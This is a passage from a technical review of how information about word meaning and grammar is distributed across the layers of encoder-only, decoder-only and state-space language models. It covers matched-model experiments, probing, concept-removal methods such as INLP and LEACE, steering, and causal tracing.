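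The results for nouns and verbs also limit how much the mask can explain. On the original sentences, Llama 2 scored 66.8% on nouns and 58.7% on verbs. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to missing context, since 19.2% of the verbs but only 14.3% of the nouns came first in their sentence. But repeating the sentence narrowed the gap only from 8.1 to 7.1 points, so most of the gap must have another cause.

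The peak depended most on which token the vector came from. Besides the word itself, Liu and colleagues tested the token just before it in the second copy. In "the bank of the river the bank of the river", this is the "the" before the second "bank". Accuracy from the hidden state of this "the" rose with depth, while accuracy from "bank" rose and then fell. Near the output, the model is predicting the next word at each position, so information about "bank" becomes easier to read one position earlier.

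Repetition makes this effect stronger than in ordinary text, because the model has just processed the same phrase and can predict "bank" by copying it. Similarly, the question asks for a word that expresses the meaning, so the model has to prepare an answer in the colon's hidden state. Liu and colleagues say that accuracy from the colon rises monotonically, but it was highest at layers 21 and 28, so it must level off or fall before layer 32.

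Whether the peak in Llama 2 comes early or late therefore depends on which token the researcher reads. A comparison with BERT that uses only the word's own vector would miss this. Researchers would also need matched pairs of models to isolate the effect of the architecture.

### Exceptions to the late decline

Other decoder-only models often show a similar rise and fall. Scott and colleagues found that the two uses of an ambiguous word were furthest apart in the middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, and moved partly back together in the late layers. When they converted each layer's hidden state into next-token probabilities with the model's output matrix, the predictions for the two uses differed most in the final layers.

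Anisotropy probably doesn't explain why distances peak in the middle layers. Scott and colleagues didn't correct their cosine distances for it, but they cite Razzhigaev and colleagues (2024), who found that anisotropy in decoder-only models is strongest in the middle layers, which would make distances there smaller. The difference in final predictions is weaker evidence, because Scott and colleagues kept only sentence pairs whose next-token predictions clearly differed.

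*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports some exceptions. It uses a measure based on cosine similarity that is high when a vector mainly reflects which word it represents, and lower when the word's senses are better separated. For the 12-layer models, it gives values for layers 0 to 11.

| Model | Layer 0 | Lowest value | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.735 | 0.290 (layer 11) | 0.290 |
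| BERT | 0.662 | 0.209 (layer 11) | 0.209 |
| ELECTRA | 0.686 | 0.250 (layer 6) | 0.542 |

GPT-2 has a causal mask and a next-token target, yet by this measure it separates senses best at its last layer. In Llama-2-13B, the lowest of the five reported values is 0.262 at layer 10 of 40, the same relative depth as Liu and colleagues' corrected peak with repeated sentences. The value then rises to 0.476 at layer 20, the last layer reported. Two models with the same kind of mask and target can therefore differ in where they separate senses best.

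BERT and ELECTRA both allow attention to the whole text, but word identity becomes more prominent again in ELECTRA's upper layers. This may be because ELECTRA's last layer has to detect replaced words, so it needs information about the actual input word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* describes the measure as decreasing with depth in all models, but ELECTRA's values more than double between layers 6 and 11.

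*Does Representation Matter?* reports that intermediate layers did better than final layers on practical tasks in both transformers and state-space models, which process text without attention. This suggests that the middle peak doesn't depend on attention, but the result can't separate the effect of predicting the next token from that of reading left to right.

### What a decoder can compute at other positions

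The causal mask limits each hidden state, but with enough padding the whole network can still compute what an encoder computes. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that every unmasked transformer with $\ell$ layers has a causally masked counterpart with $\ell$ layers that produces the same outputs. For a text of $n$ tokens, the masked model needs $\ell n$ blank padding tokens after the text.

The construction divides the padding into $\ell$ blocks of $n$ tokens, one for each layer of the encoder. For a two-layer encoder and the five-word input "The bank by the river", the words occupy positions 1 to 5, and the padding blocks occupy positions 6 to 10 and 11 to 15.

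At layer 1, each token in the first block attends to the five words. The mask allows this because the words all come earlier, so the block can reproduce the encoder's layer-1 hidden states. At layer 2, the second block attends to the first in the same way and reproduces the encoder's layer-2 hidden states. The encoder's final vector for "bank", including the effect of "river", is then at position 12, while the vector at position 2 still contains nothing about "river".

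The proof uses an idealised form of attention in which each head attends only to the tokens with the highest score, averaging them if there is a tie. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every available token some weight. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that softmax attention can reproduce the idealised kind exactly when numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The construction allows different model parameters for each text length, and it is unclear whether one fixed set would be enough.

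*On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) shows the reverse simulation, in which an unmasked transformer reproduces a causally masked one. For a text of $n$ tokens and a masked model with $L$ layers, the construction needs $n(n-1)$ padding tokens and $2L+1$ layers. A 20-token text and a 24-layer model would therefore need 380 padding tokens and 49 layers. The unmasked transformer has to give each position a separate copy of the text so that later words can't influence it.

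These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Repeating a sentence, as Liu and colleagues did, gives the model some of the same extra positions, but Llama 2 need not use the second copy as the proof does. Even if a decoder reproduced every BERT vector in its padding, a probe on the original word would still have the same limit.

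## Comparisons that separate architecture from training and size

To find out how the causal mask or the training target affects a layer profile, researchers need models that are alike in size, data and training history. Few such models exist, and most of the evidence comes from studies that hold only some of these constant.

### Why the available models cannot isolate the architecture

In Tikhomirova and Wulff's experiment, the encoder-only models have 304 to 570 million parameters and the decoder-only models have 14 to 32 billion. The correlation $r$ between a model's type and the logarithm of its parameter count is 0.99. A regression that controls for size can't separate the effect of type from that of size, because the standard error of the difference between the types would be multiplied by about $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or 7. With only ten models, even a large difference could then be within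 error.

The models also differ in their number of layers, with 24 in all five encoder-only models and 24 to 64 in the decoder-only models. Comparing them by relative depth works only if each process takes up the same share of every network. Suppose instead that any decoder-only model needs four layers to turn information about the current word into a prediction of the next one. Those layers are the last 17% of a 24-layer model but only the last 6% of a 64-layer model, so the late decline would start at different relative depths for the same process. GPT-OSS is the only decoder-only model of the ten with 24 layers, and its profile is about as broad as those of most encoder-only models. This is consistent with the number of layers being the reason, but one model isn't enough to establish it.

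The hidden states also differ in width, which affects how much a probe overfits, and in whether they have been normalised. BERT normalises the output of each layer, whereas most current decoder-only models normalise the inputs to attention and the feed-forward network but not the layer's output.

Even within one model, probe results depend on where researchers take the vector. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, probed eight vectors inside each layer, such as the output of the attention step, instead of only the layer's final output. In language models, using the vector after the second normalisation step at 60% depth captured, on average, 86% of the improvement that the best combination of layer and vector gave over the last layer's output. Each kind of vector's performance also varied substantially with depth,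 so two researchers who read different vectors in the same model could report different best layers.

Training also differs, both in the later tuning for search or instructions and in the amount of text, which is generally larger for decoder-only models.

### Pairs of models trained with one recipe

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) removed most of these differences by training encoder-only and decoder-only models in pairs. Each pair has the same number of layers, the same width and the same training data, up to 2 trillion tokens. The models in the suite, called Ettin, have 17 million to 1 billion parameters and 7 to 28 layers. Weller and colleagues count five pairs, but their table of configurations lists six sizes.

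The two models in a pair differ only in attention mask and objective. Because of the objective, the decoder-only model makes more than three times as many predictions on the same text: it predicts every token, while the encoder-only model predicts 30% of them for most of its training.

Encoder-only and decoder-only models each did better at the tasks people usually use them for. On MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the 150-million-parameter encoder-only model scored 89.2 and the 400-million-parameter decoder-only model scored 88.2. On generative tasks, the 400-million decoder-only model beat the 1-billion encoder-only model on average. There were exceptions, such as ARC, a set of science questions that Weller and colleagues describe as closer to classification. On ARC, the 400-million encoder-only model scored 35.6 and the matching decoder-only model scored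 33.6.

Weller and colleagues measured performance on tasks, not how well a probe can read each layer, so these results do not show where either model represents anything. One model can do better than another on MNLI even if their layer profiles have the same shape. No published study appears to have probed the Ettin pairs layer by layer, and a search of preprints from July 2025 onwards found none.

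Such a study would require fairly few resources, since the models and their training data are public. Size, width and data could not explain a difference between the profiles of the two models in a pair. Two of the sizes, 400 million and 1 billion parameters, both have 28 layers, so comparing them would also show the effect of width at a fixed depth. But the pairs can't separate the effect of the mask from that of the objective, because the two always change together.

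Weller and colleagues also continued training finished models with the other mask and objective, for 50 billion tokens at most sizes. For the decoder-only models, they removed the causal mask and hid some of the words, but the model still had to predict each missing word from the hidden state one position earlier. In "The river bank was muddy", the final hidden state of "river" has to predict "bank" both before and after the conversion, although the converted model can also use the words that come after "bank".

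These converted models could help separate the two explanations for the late decline in decoder-only models. The decline should persist after conversion if meaning fades from a word's own vector because that vector must be used to predict the next word, but shrink if meaning fades because the mask hides later words.

The converted models still differed from models trained as encoders from the start. The converted 400-million-parameter model scored 41.4 on MS MARCO, a test of finding the right passage for a search query, and the original encoder-only model scored 42.2. The conversion hardly changed the decoder-only models' scores on MNLI. In the other direction, a 1-billion-parameter encoder-only model that Weller and colleagues converted into a decoder scored 37.0 on a version of the multiple-choice test MMLU and 18.9 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. The model trained as a decoder throughout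 scored 27.0 and 32.0. These two models have the same size, mask and final objective, so the large differences must come from the order and amount of training.

### Switching the objective and switching back

Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, tested whether a temporary change of objective has lasting effects. They started from trained encoder-only models with about 150 and 350 million parameters. They trained one copy of each on biomedical text with a causal mask and next-token prediction, then returned it to full attention and masked-word prediction for a final phase a tenth as long. They trained the other copy on the same text with masked-word prediction throughout. At the end, both copies had the same size, attention mask and objective.

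Their hidden states still differed. To compare two models at a layer, Touchent and de la Clergerie put the vectors for the same texts into matrices $X$ and $Y$, centred each column, and calculated

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(L^2)}}, \qquad K = XX^\top, \quad L = YY^\top .$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is 1 if two matrices are the same apart from a rotation or a change of overall scale. Divergence was measured as $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$, then divided by the divergence between two masked-word models with different random seeds. The ratio was between 5 and 44 in layers 0 to 7 and near 1 in the middle and upper layers.

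The lasting effect of next-token training therefore seems to be near the input, but the ratio exaggerates the contrast between layers. Suppose the detour adds 10 percentage points of divergence at every layer. The ratio would be 11 in a layer where random seeds alone produce 1 point, but only 1.17 in a layer where they produce 60. Touchent and de la Clergerie found that continued training heavily changed the middle and upper layers under either objective, so a moderate effect there could easily go unnoticed.

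Their freezing experiments are stronger evidence. On eight French biomedical tasks, the smaller model averaged 61.6 after the detour and 58.9 without it. Freezing layers 0 to 7 during next-token training lowered the 61.6 average to 59.3, while freezing layers 8 to 14 lowered it only to 61.2. The benefit therefore depended on changes to the lower layers during training.

But a layer can be essential for learning something without afterwards containing it in a form that works on its own. When Touchent and de la Clergerie copied those layers, 0 to 7, from the detour model into the masked-word model, a linear probe on one classification task scored 0.9 points lower than before. Copying the middle layers recovered 35% of the 7.1-point gap between the two models.

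They didn't report layer profiles, and CKA can't replace them, because doubling the length of the vectors along one direction changes CKA, while an unpenalised linear probe can compensate by halving a weight. They did train probes on the classification token to detect whether a document contained an inserted medical fact. The probe was right 62.2% of the time on the detour model and 51.6% on the other. Training history can therefore change a probe's score even when the architecture, size, data and final objective are the same.

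They also ran the reverse experiment on the 270-million-parameter Gemma-3, a decoder-only model. They removed its causal mask and trained it to predict masked words for 10 billion tokens, then put the causal mask back and returned to next-token prediction for 1 billion tokens. The remaining divergence was 26.3%, compared with 67.2% for the larger encoder-only model. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that next-token prediction, which learns from every position, erases earlier training faster than masked-word prediction does. They call the comparison exploratory because the models also differ in family and language.

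The effect of the causal mask is hard to isolate in a trained model. If a researcher removes the mask without further training, the attention heads receive later tokens that they were not trained to handle, and any change in the profile may reflect this disruption. Further training can let the model adapt, but it also requires a new objective, because next-token prediction no longer works when each position can see the token it has to predict.

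### Does next-token training create the middle peak?

Skean and colleagues argue that the training objective is the main cause of the differences they found between models. They measured the entropy of a text's hidden states at each layer. If $Z$ contains one row per token and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, the version of the measure that they typically used is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

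Four token vectors of equal length have an entropy of 2 bits if they are at right angles to one another, and 0 if they all point in the same direction.

Entropy and related measures changed sharply in the middle layers of Pythia, a decoder-only transformer, and Mamba, which has no attention but also predicts the next token, but stayed more stable in BERT. Skean and colleagues found a similar drop in entropy in image models that predict an image piece by piece, and concluded that the training objective matters more than the kind of data.

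However, the models were not matched. BERT differs from Pythia in its attention mask, training data and tokeniser as well as its objective, while Mamba has the same reading order and objective as Pythia.

The drop in entropy also can't be necessary for good middle layers. Skean and colleagues report that intermediate layers beat the last one in every architecture they tested, by an average of 2% to 16%. These include BERT, whose entropy changed little, and models made by removing the causal mask from trained decoders. Next-token training may make the middle layers more compressed, but a model can have its best layer before the output without such training.

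The evidence from image models is also disputed. Odonnat and colleagues note that Skean and colleagues found the last layer best in image models that don't predict piece by piece, while two other groups found intermediate layers better in some of these models. Odonnat and colleagues then compared four families of image models, all with 307 million parameters. Choosing the best layer and vector improved average accuracy over the last layer's output by 1.8 points in AIMv2, which predicts piece by piece, and by 1.7, 2.4 and 4.4 points in the other three families. If predicting piece by piece were the reason the last layer is a poor choice, AIMv2 should have improved the most.

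Changing the test data also moved the peak when the model stayed the same. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean images and tested them on corrupted ones, and the best-performing probes came from earlier layers as the corruption became more severe.

### Models that work without attention

State-space models, such as Mamba, process tokens from left to right and summarise the text so far in a fixed-size state, instead of attending to each earlier token. If attention causes the middle peak, these models shouldn't have one.

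Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, compared 21 models: six transformers, nine state-space or similar recurrent models, and six hybrids that combine attention with recurrence. In one task, the models had to give the value of one key from a prompt containing 35 key-value pairs. In the other, they had to answer a question from a prompt containing 13 documents, one of which contained the answer. The researchers used a linear probe to predict the position of the relevant pair or document from the final token's hidden state.

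The probe's accuracy peaked before the output in all 42 combinations of model and task. In 35 of them, the peak was between one third and two thirds of the way through the model. If peaks were equally likely at any depth, about 14 would fall in that range. However, many of the models are closely related, so the 42 cases are not independent.

Four of the models have between 2.7 and 2.8 billion parameters and share their training data and tokenisation, which makes them the best matched in the study. The table gives the probe's highest accuracy and the relative depth at which it occurs.

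| Model | Attention | Key–value task | Depth | Document task | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | every layer | 99.8% | 0.47 | 63.9% | 0.34 |
| Mamba-2.8B | none | 70.7% | 0.64 | 46.5% | 0.56 |
| Mamba2-2.7B | none | 79.8% | 0.41 | 44.6% | 0.16 |
| Mamba2Attn-2.7B | some layers | 99.9% | 0.58 | 58.8% | 0.59 |

Mamba2Attn adds attention to Mamba2, and both have 64 layers. Mamba2Attn's peak is deeper than Mamba2's by 0.17 on the key–value task and by 0.44 on the document task. The peaks of Mamba and Mamba2, neither of which has attention, differ by 0.23 and 0.41 on the same tasks. Changing the type of recurrence can apparently move the peak about as far as adding attention can, so the deeper peak in Mamba2Attn is only weak evidence that attention moves the peak towards the output.

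Compression doesn't explain the decline in probe accuracy after the peak either. At the output, transformers kept 87% of their highest token diversity (the number of directions in which a text's token vectors vary), while state-space models kept only 55%. But on the key–value task, probe accuracy fell almost equally from its peak to the last layer, by 15.8 points in transformers and 15.5 in state-space models. These accuracy figures exclude Qwen2.5-32B, which is much larger than the other models.

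The task itself may account for the rise and fall. At the final token, the model has to gather information about where the answer is and then prepare the answer. Once it has retrieved the value, it no longer needs to keep the value's position. Almost any model that does these steps in order would have a peak somewhere before the output. A word's concreteness is different because much of that information is available from the word itself at layer 0.

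All 21 models read from left to right and predict the next token, so their results show only that attention is not necessary for an early or middle peak. BERT does neither, and its best layer can still come before the output, so a causal mask and next-token training are not necessary either. Each of the three could still affect where the peak is.

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, provide a better-controlled test of how attention affects the profile. They trained seven kinds of decoder-only model, closely matched in size, from scratch on the same data. One had full attention in every layer. The others alternated full-attention layers with more efficient ones that either attended only to nearby tokens or used recurrence. The researchers hid a fact in a long text, asked about it, and probed the final token at each layer.

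In the model with full attention throughout, accuracy grew steadily across the middle layers. In the hybrids, it rose almost only at the full-attention layers in the middle, and the layers between them added little or reduced it. All seven kinds of model had nearly the same loss on ordinary text, so two models can predict text about equally well even when the same information becomes readable at different layers.

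The result is about facts that the final token has to retrieve from far away. Determining a word's concreteness may require little context or only nearby words, in which case the layers that use less compute could contribute as much as the full-attention layers. The jumps in accuracy would then disappear, even in the same models.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A researcher could separate the effect of the causal mask from that of the training objective by training four versions of one model. All four would receive the same texts with the same randomly selected words to predict, so they would make the same number of predictions. They would differ in whether attention has a causal mask and in which hidden state is used to predict each selected word.

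| | Predict from the word's own position | Predict from the position before |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | close to BERT | close to Ettin's converted decoders |
| Causal mask | restore a word from the text before it | close to an ordinary decoder-only model |

As in BERT's training, a mask token should replace only some of the selected words, and the rest should stay visible or become random words. Otherwise the versions in the first column would never have to predict anything from the position of a visible word, which is where the probe will read.

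To test the effect of size, the researcher could use the shapes of the two largest Ettin models, which both have 28 layers but differ in width. With three random seeds, this requires 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 training runs. The researcher can then apply the isolated, template and averaged extraction methods to the same trained models. Because every model has 28 layers, the researcher can compare scores layer by layer without converting to relative depth.

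Let $C$ be a summary of location, such as the centre of mass. The interaction between mask and extraction method is

$$I = (C_{\text{full, sentences}} - C_{\text{full, isolated}}) - (C_{\text{causal, sentences}} - C_{\text{causal, isolated}}).$$

If sentences move the centre 0.1 towards the input with full attention and 0.4 with a causal mask, then $I = -0.1 - (-0.4) = 0.3$. The same formula works for the two prediction positions. The possible explanations predict different results:

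| Explanation | Effect of extraction method | Effect of mask or prediction position | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method alone | yes | no | 0 |
| Architecture alone | no | yes | 0 |
| Both, independently | yes | yes | 0 |
| Method depends on architecture | depends on the model | depends on the method | not 0 |

If size explains the usual difference between encoder-only and decoder-only models, the four versions should have similar profiles at each size, and those profiles should change between sizes. This design varies size only through width, so testing depth would require further runs with a different number of layers.

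Comparing the four versions also separates the two explanations for the late decline. If the need to predict the next word causes it, both versions in the second column should lose information about the current word near the output, whatever their mask. If the causal mask causes it, both versions in the bottom row should lose that information. The researcher should probe neighbouring positions too, since information lost from one position's vector may become readable in another's.

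Three seeds would be enough to detect only fairly large effects. Suppose the location varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. At one size, comparing the six models with a causal mask to the six without gives a standard error of about 0.03, so a shift of 0.06 would just be detectable. For an interaction between mask and prediction position, the standard error doubles to 0.06. The interaction with extraction method is easier to measure because both methods are applied to each model, so variation between seeds that affects them equally cancels out.

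The length of training matters too. Touchent and de la Clergerie describe a study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) in which next-token training followed by masked-word training beat masked-word training alone, with 100 billion tokens in total. With about 2 trillion tokens, Weller and colleagues found that masked-word training alone did better, and they suggest that next-token training has an advantage mainly when data are limited. An experiment with short training runs could therefore measure how quickly each version learns rather than its final profile. Probing checkpoints throughout training would show whether the profiles had stopped changing.

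A researcher could start by applying all three extraction methods to the existing Ettin models, both the original pairs and the converted versions. But a late decline that remained after the mask was removed would be hard to interpret. At most sizes, the converted models spent only about 2% of their training without the mask, so the decline could come from the prediction position or be left over from earlier training.

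## Whether the model uses information where a probe finds it

A probe can read a property from a layer even if no later part of the model uses it. To test whether the model uses the property, researchers change the hidden states at a layer and measure how the output changes. These interventions often identify a different layer than the probe does, and two interventions on the same model can also give conflicting results.

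### Properties the training task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on a task that a grammatical property could not help them solve, then probed the models for that property. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version, the researchers kept only training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose an answer. They trained comparison models on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

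In one of the researchers' recurrent networks, a probe for tense scored 82.8% after training on past-tense data and 82.9% after training on mixed-tense data, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When they started with random vectors instead, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance. In another test, on strings of letters, a probe could detect a letter that the researchers had inserted at random into half the strings, even though the letter was irrelevant to the task.

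These models were recurrent networks and sums of word vectors, not transformers. The argument is also weaker for language models, because almost any property of a word could help a little in predicting text. The experiment shows that a model can keep information that its task doesn't require, but not how often BERT or Llama does so.

### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by removing a property from BERT's hidden states. They first trained a linear classifier to predict the property. If its weights form the matrix $W$, the part of a hidden state $h$ that the classifier can't read is

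$$h' = (I - W^{+}W)\,h, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad Wh' = 0,$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. For a single weight vector $w$ of length 1, this is $h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$. With $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, the classifier reads $w \cdot h = 2$. Subtracting $2w$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, from which it reads 0.

A new classifier may still find the property in the altered vectors, so they repeated the step until a classifier did barely better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then passed the altered vectors through the rest of the model and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. A drop in accuracy counts as evidence that the model uses the property only if it is larger than the drop in the control.

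The table shows their results for the final layer of the 12-layer BERT. Before any removal, the model predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
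| Types of names | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that a probe can read but the model doesn't use at this point. A probe recognised the start of a phrase 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer, yet removing the information did no damage. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing them took out 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was almost as destructive.

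Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy does not correlate with the damage from removing a property. The rank correlation is close to zero, but with only six properties it would have to be nearly 0.9 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The phrase-boundary result is therefore better evidence than the lack of correlation.

### Where removal did the most damage

They then removed properties from earlier layers and let the remaining layers run as usual. The layer where removal mattered most depended on whether BERT's input included the word it had to predict. If it did, the task was mostly to copy the word, and removing information about broad parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy most at layer 11, by 41 points. A probe could read the same property with over 80% accuracy at every layer.

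When a mask token hid the word, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes read parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers. For types of names, masking the word moved the most important layer from 11 to 4. Tenney and colleagues described a BERT pipeline in which parts of speech come early, but when the word is visible, as it was in their study, the removal results place BERT's use of parts of speech near the output.

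Removing a property from an early layer may have little effect even if the model uses the property there. When Elazar and colleagues removed broad parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. Removal from a later layer lowered the scores by 17 to 46 points. The removal method, INLP, erases only what a linear classifier can read, so later layers can use the remaining non-linear traces to make the property readable again.

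### Damage to other properties

The random control can't detect every kind of unintended damage. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can give weight to features that merely correlate with a property, even when the property's own features predict it perfectly. Removing the probe's direction then damages the correlated features too.

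For example, suppose each hidden state has two numbers. The first reflects a property, and the model uses only the second for its task. Words A and B have the property, with hidden states $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. Words C and D lack it, with $(-1, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$. The sign of the first number is enough to identify the property. But the classifiers in INLP place their boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. That distance is 1 for a boundary that uses only the first number and 1.41 for one that weights both numbers equally, so the classifier learns the direction $(1, 1)$.

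Projecting out this direction turns the four states into $(0, 0)$, $(2, -2)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(-2, 2)$. A and C are now identical, so the model can't distinguish them, and its performance drops even though it never used the property. A classifier can still separate B from D, so the removal is also incomplete. A second round of INLP would remove the direction $(1, -1)$ and reduce all four states to $(0, 0)$.

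Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in practice. They trained text classifiers on data in which a property never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. Whenever the property and the task label were correlated in the data used for removal, running INLP on that property still reduced accuracy, eventually to chance on sentence pairs and to below 60% on two collections of tweets. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifiers relied on the property.

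Later methods remove fewer directions. For each label, mean projection removes the one direction that runs from the average of the other labels' vectors to the average of that label's vectors. In the example, the two averages are $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$, so mean projection removes only the first number and does no harm. Belrose and colleagues proved that their method, LEACE, removes all linear information about a property.

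*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the BERT experiment with all three methods. The table gives the percentage of words that BERT still predicted correctly, with the result for random directions in brackets. The starting accuracy was again 94.1%.

| Removal method | Grammatical relations | Fine parts of speech | Broad parts of speech |
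|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so the results for those two are not evidence that the model uses them. With the newer methods, targeted removal always did more damage than random removal, but the effects were far smaller. Removing broad parts of speech lowered performance by 21 points with INLP and 4 with LEACE. The largest drop came from removing grammatical relations with INLP, but from removing fine parts of speech with LEACE.

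Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on earlier layers, so the findings about layers 3 and 11 still depend on INLP. The objection about correlated properties also partly applies to the newer methods. If words like A and C were twice as common as words like B and D, the averages would be about $(1.67, 0.33)$ and $(-1.67, -0.33)$, and mean projection would again remove part of the second number. This is a serious problem for word ratings, because removing age of acquisition from a hidden state will also remove some information about word frequency.

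### Steering along the probe's direction

A researcher can also add a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden state, rather than remove the property, and see whether the output changes as expected. Xun (2026) used such steering in *Lagged Coupling* to argue that, during training, representations become readable by a probe before they affect the output. Each test used one layer chosen in advance, so the result doesn't show a lag across layers.

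The experiment covered six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. For each of four kinds of task, Xun trained a probe for the target variable and then added its direction to the hidden state. The effect $e$ is the change in the score of the designated answer relative to its strongest competitor. Comparing it with the effects of random directions of the same length gives

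$$z = \frac{e - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}} .$$

The probes were almost perfect from step 1,000 onwards in every model. Steering had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, where $z$ lay between −2 and 2. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the output away from the answer. It helped only once, in the largest model at step 8,000 ($z = 2.49$), and the effect was gone by step 16,000.

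Probes could already read the variables at the first checkpoint, and steering still had no clear effect at the last. These results don't establish a lag between the two, because the experiment observed neither the start of readability nor the start of lasting causal influence. The experiment also had no untrained checkpoint, so it can't show whether the probes read something the models had learned or just the wording of the prompts.

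The measurements were also coarse in the larger models. The largest effect anywhere was 0.016, while a typical random edit changed the score by about 0.03 in the two largest models. Xun reports flat effects at all the strengths tested, which makes it less likely that the edits were too weak to show an effect. A replication on two OLMo-2 models supported the same conclusion, but it counted only as weak evidence under the study's own rules.

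In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, a 2026 paper on models trained with images and text, a probe scored 100% at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, while intervening on a single layer had the largest effect at layer 5. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports mixed results for speech models. In Whisper, a probe for the speaker's gender worked best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23, and probe and steering performance were uncorrelated across layers. In HuBERT, a probe for age worked best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12, with a correlation of 0.64. A probe can therefore help narrow down which layer to intervene on in one model but not in another.

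In the remaining study, *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), steering along a direction from a syntax probe changed nothing at any strength. Activation patching, which replaces one input's hidden state with another's, did have a clear effect, which depended on the layer.

Steering can fail in this way even if the model uses the property. Suppose a hidden state is $(y + n, n)$, where $y$ is the property and $n$ is unrelated noise. The best linear probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. If the model adds the two numbers, it gets $y + 2n$, which rises by 1 when $y$ rises by 1. Adding any multiple of $(1, -1)$ to the state leaves this sum unchanged, so steering along the probe's direction has no effect. Replacing the state with one that has a different $y$ and the same $n$ does change the sum.

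### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Research on factual knowledge offers a larger test of whether interventions agree. Causal tracing looks for the layers that carry a fact through the model. The researcher runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and stores the hidden states. A second run adds noise to the subject's word vectors, which makes the model lose the answer. The researcher then restores the original state at one position and layer and measures how much of the answer's probability returns:

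$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}} .$$

For the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring one state brought it back to 0.5, the tracing effect would be 0.54.

Earlier work had used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit when changing a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits worked better at the layers where tracing had located the fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a decoder-only model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they edited the feed-forward weights of one layer at a time, using a method called ROME, to make the model give a false answer.

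The tracing effect did not predict edit success. At layer 6, the usual choice for these edits, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how easy the edits were. Average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. On average across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

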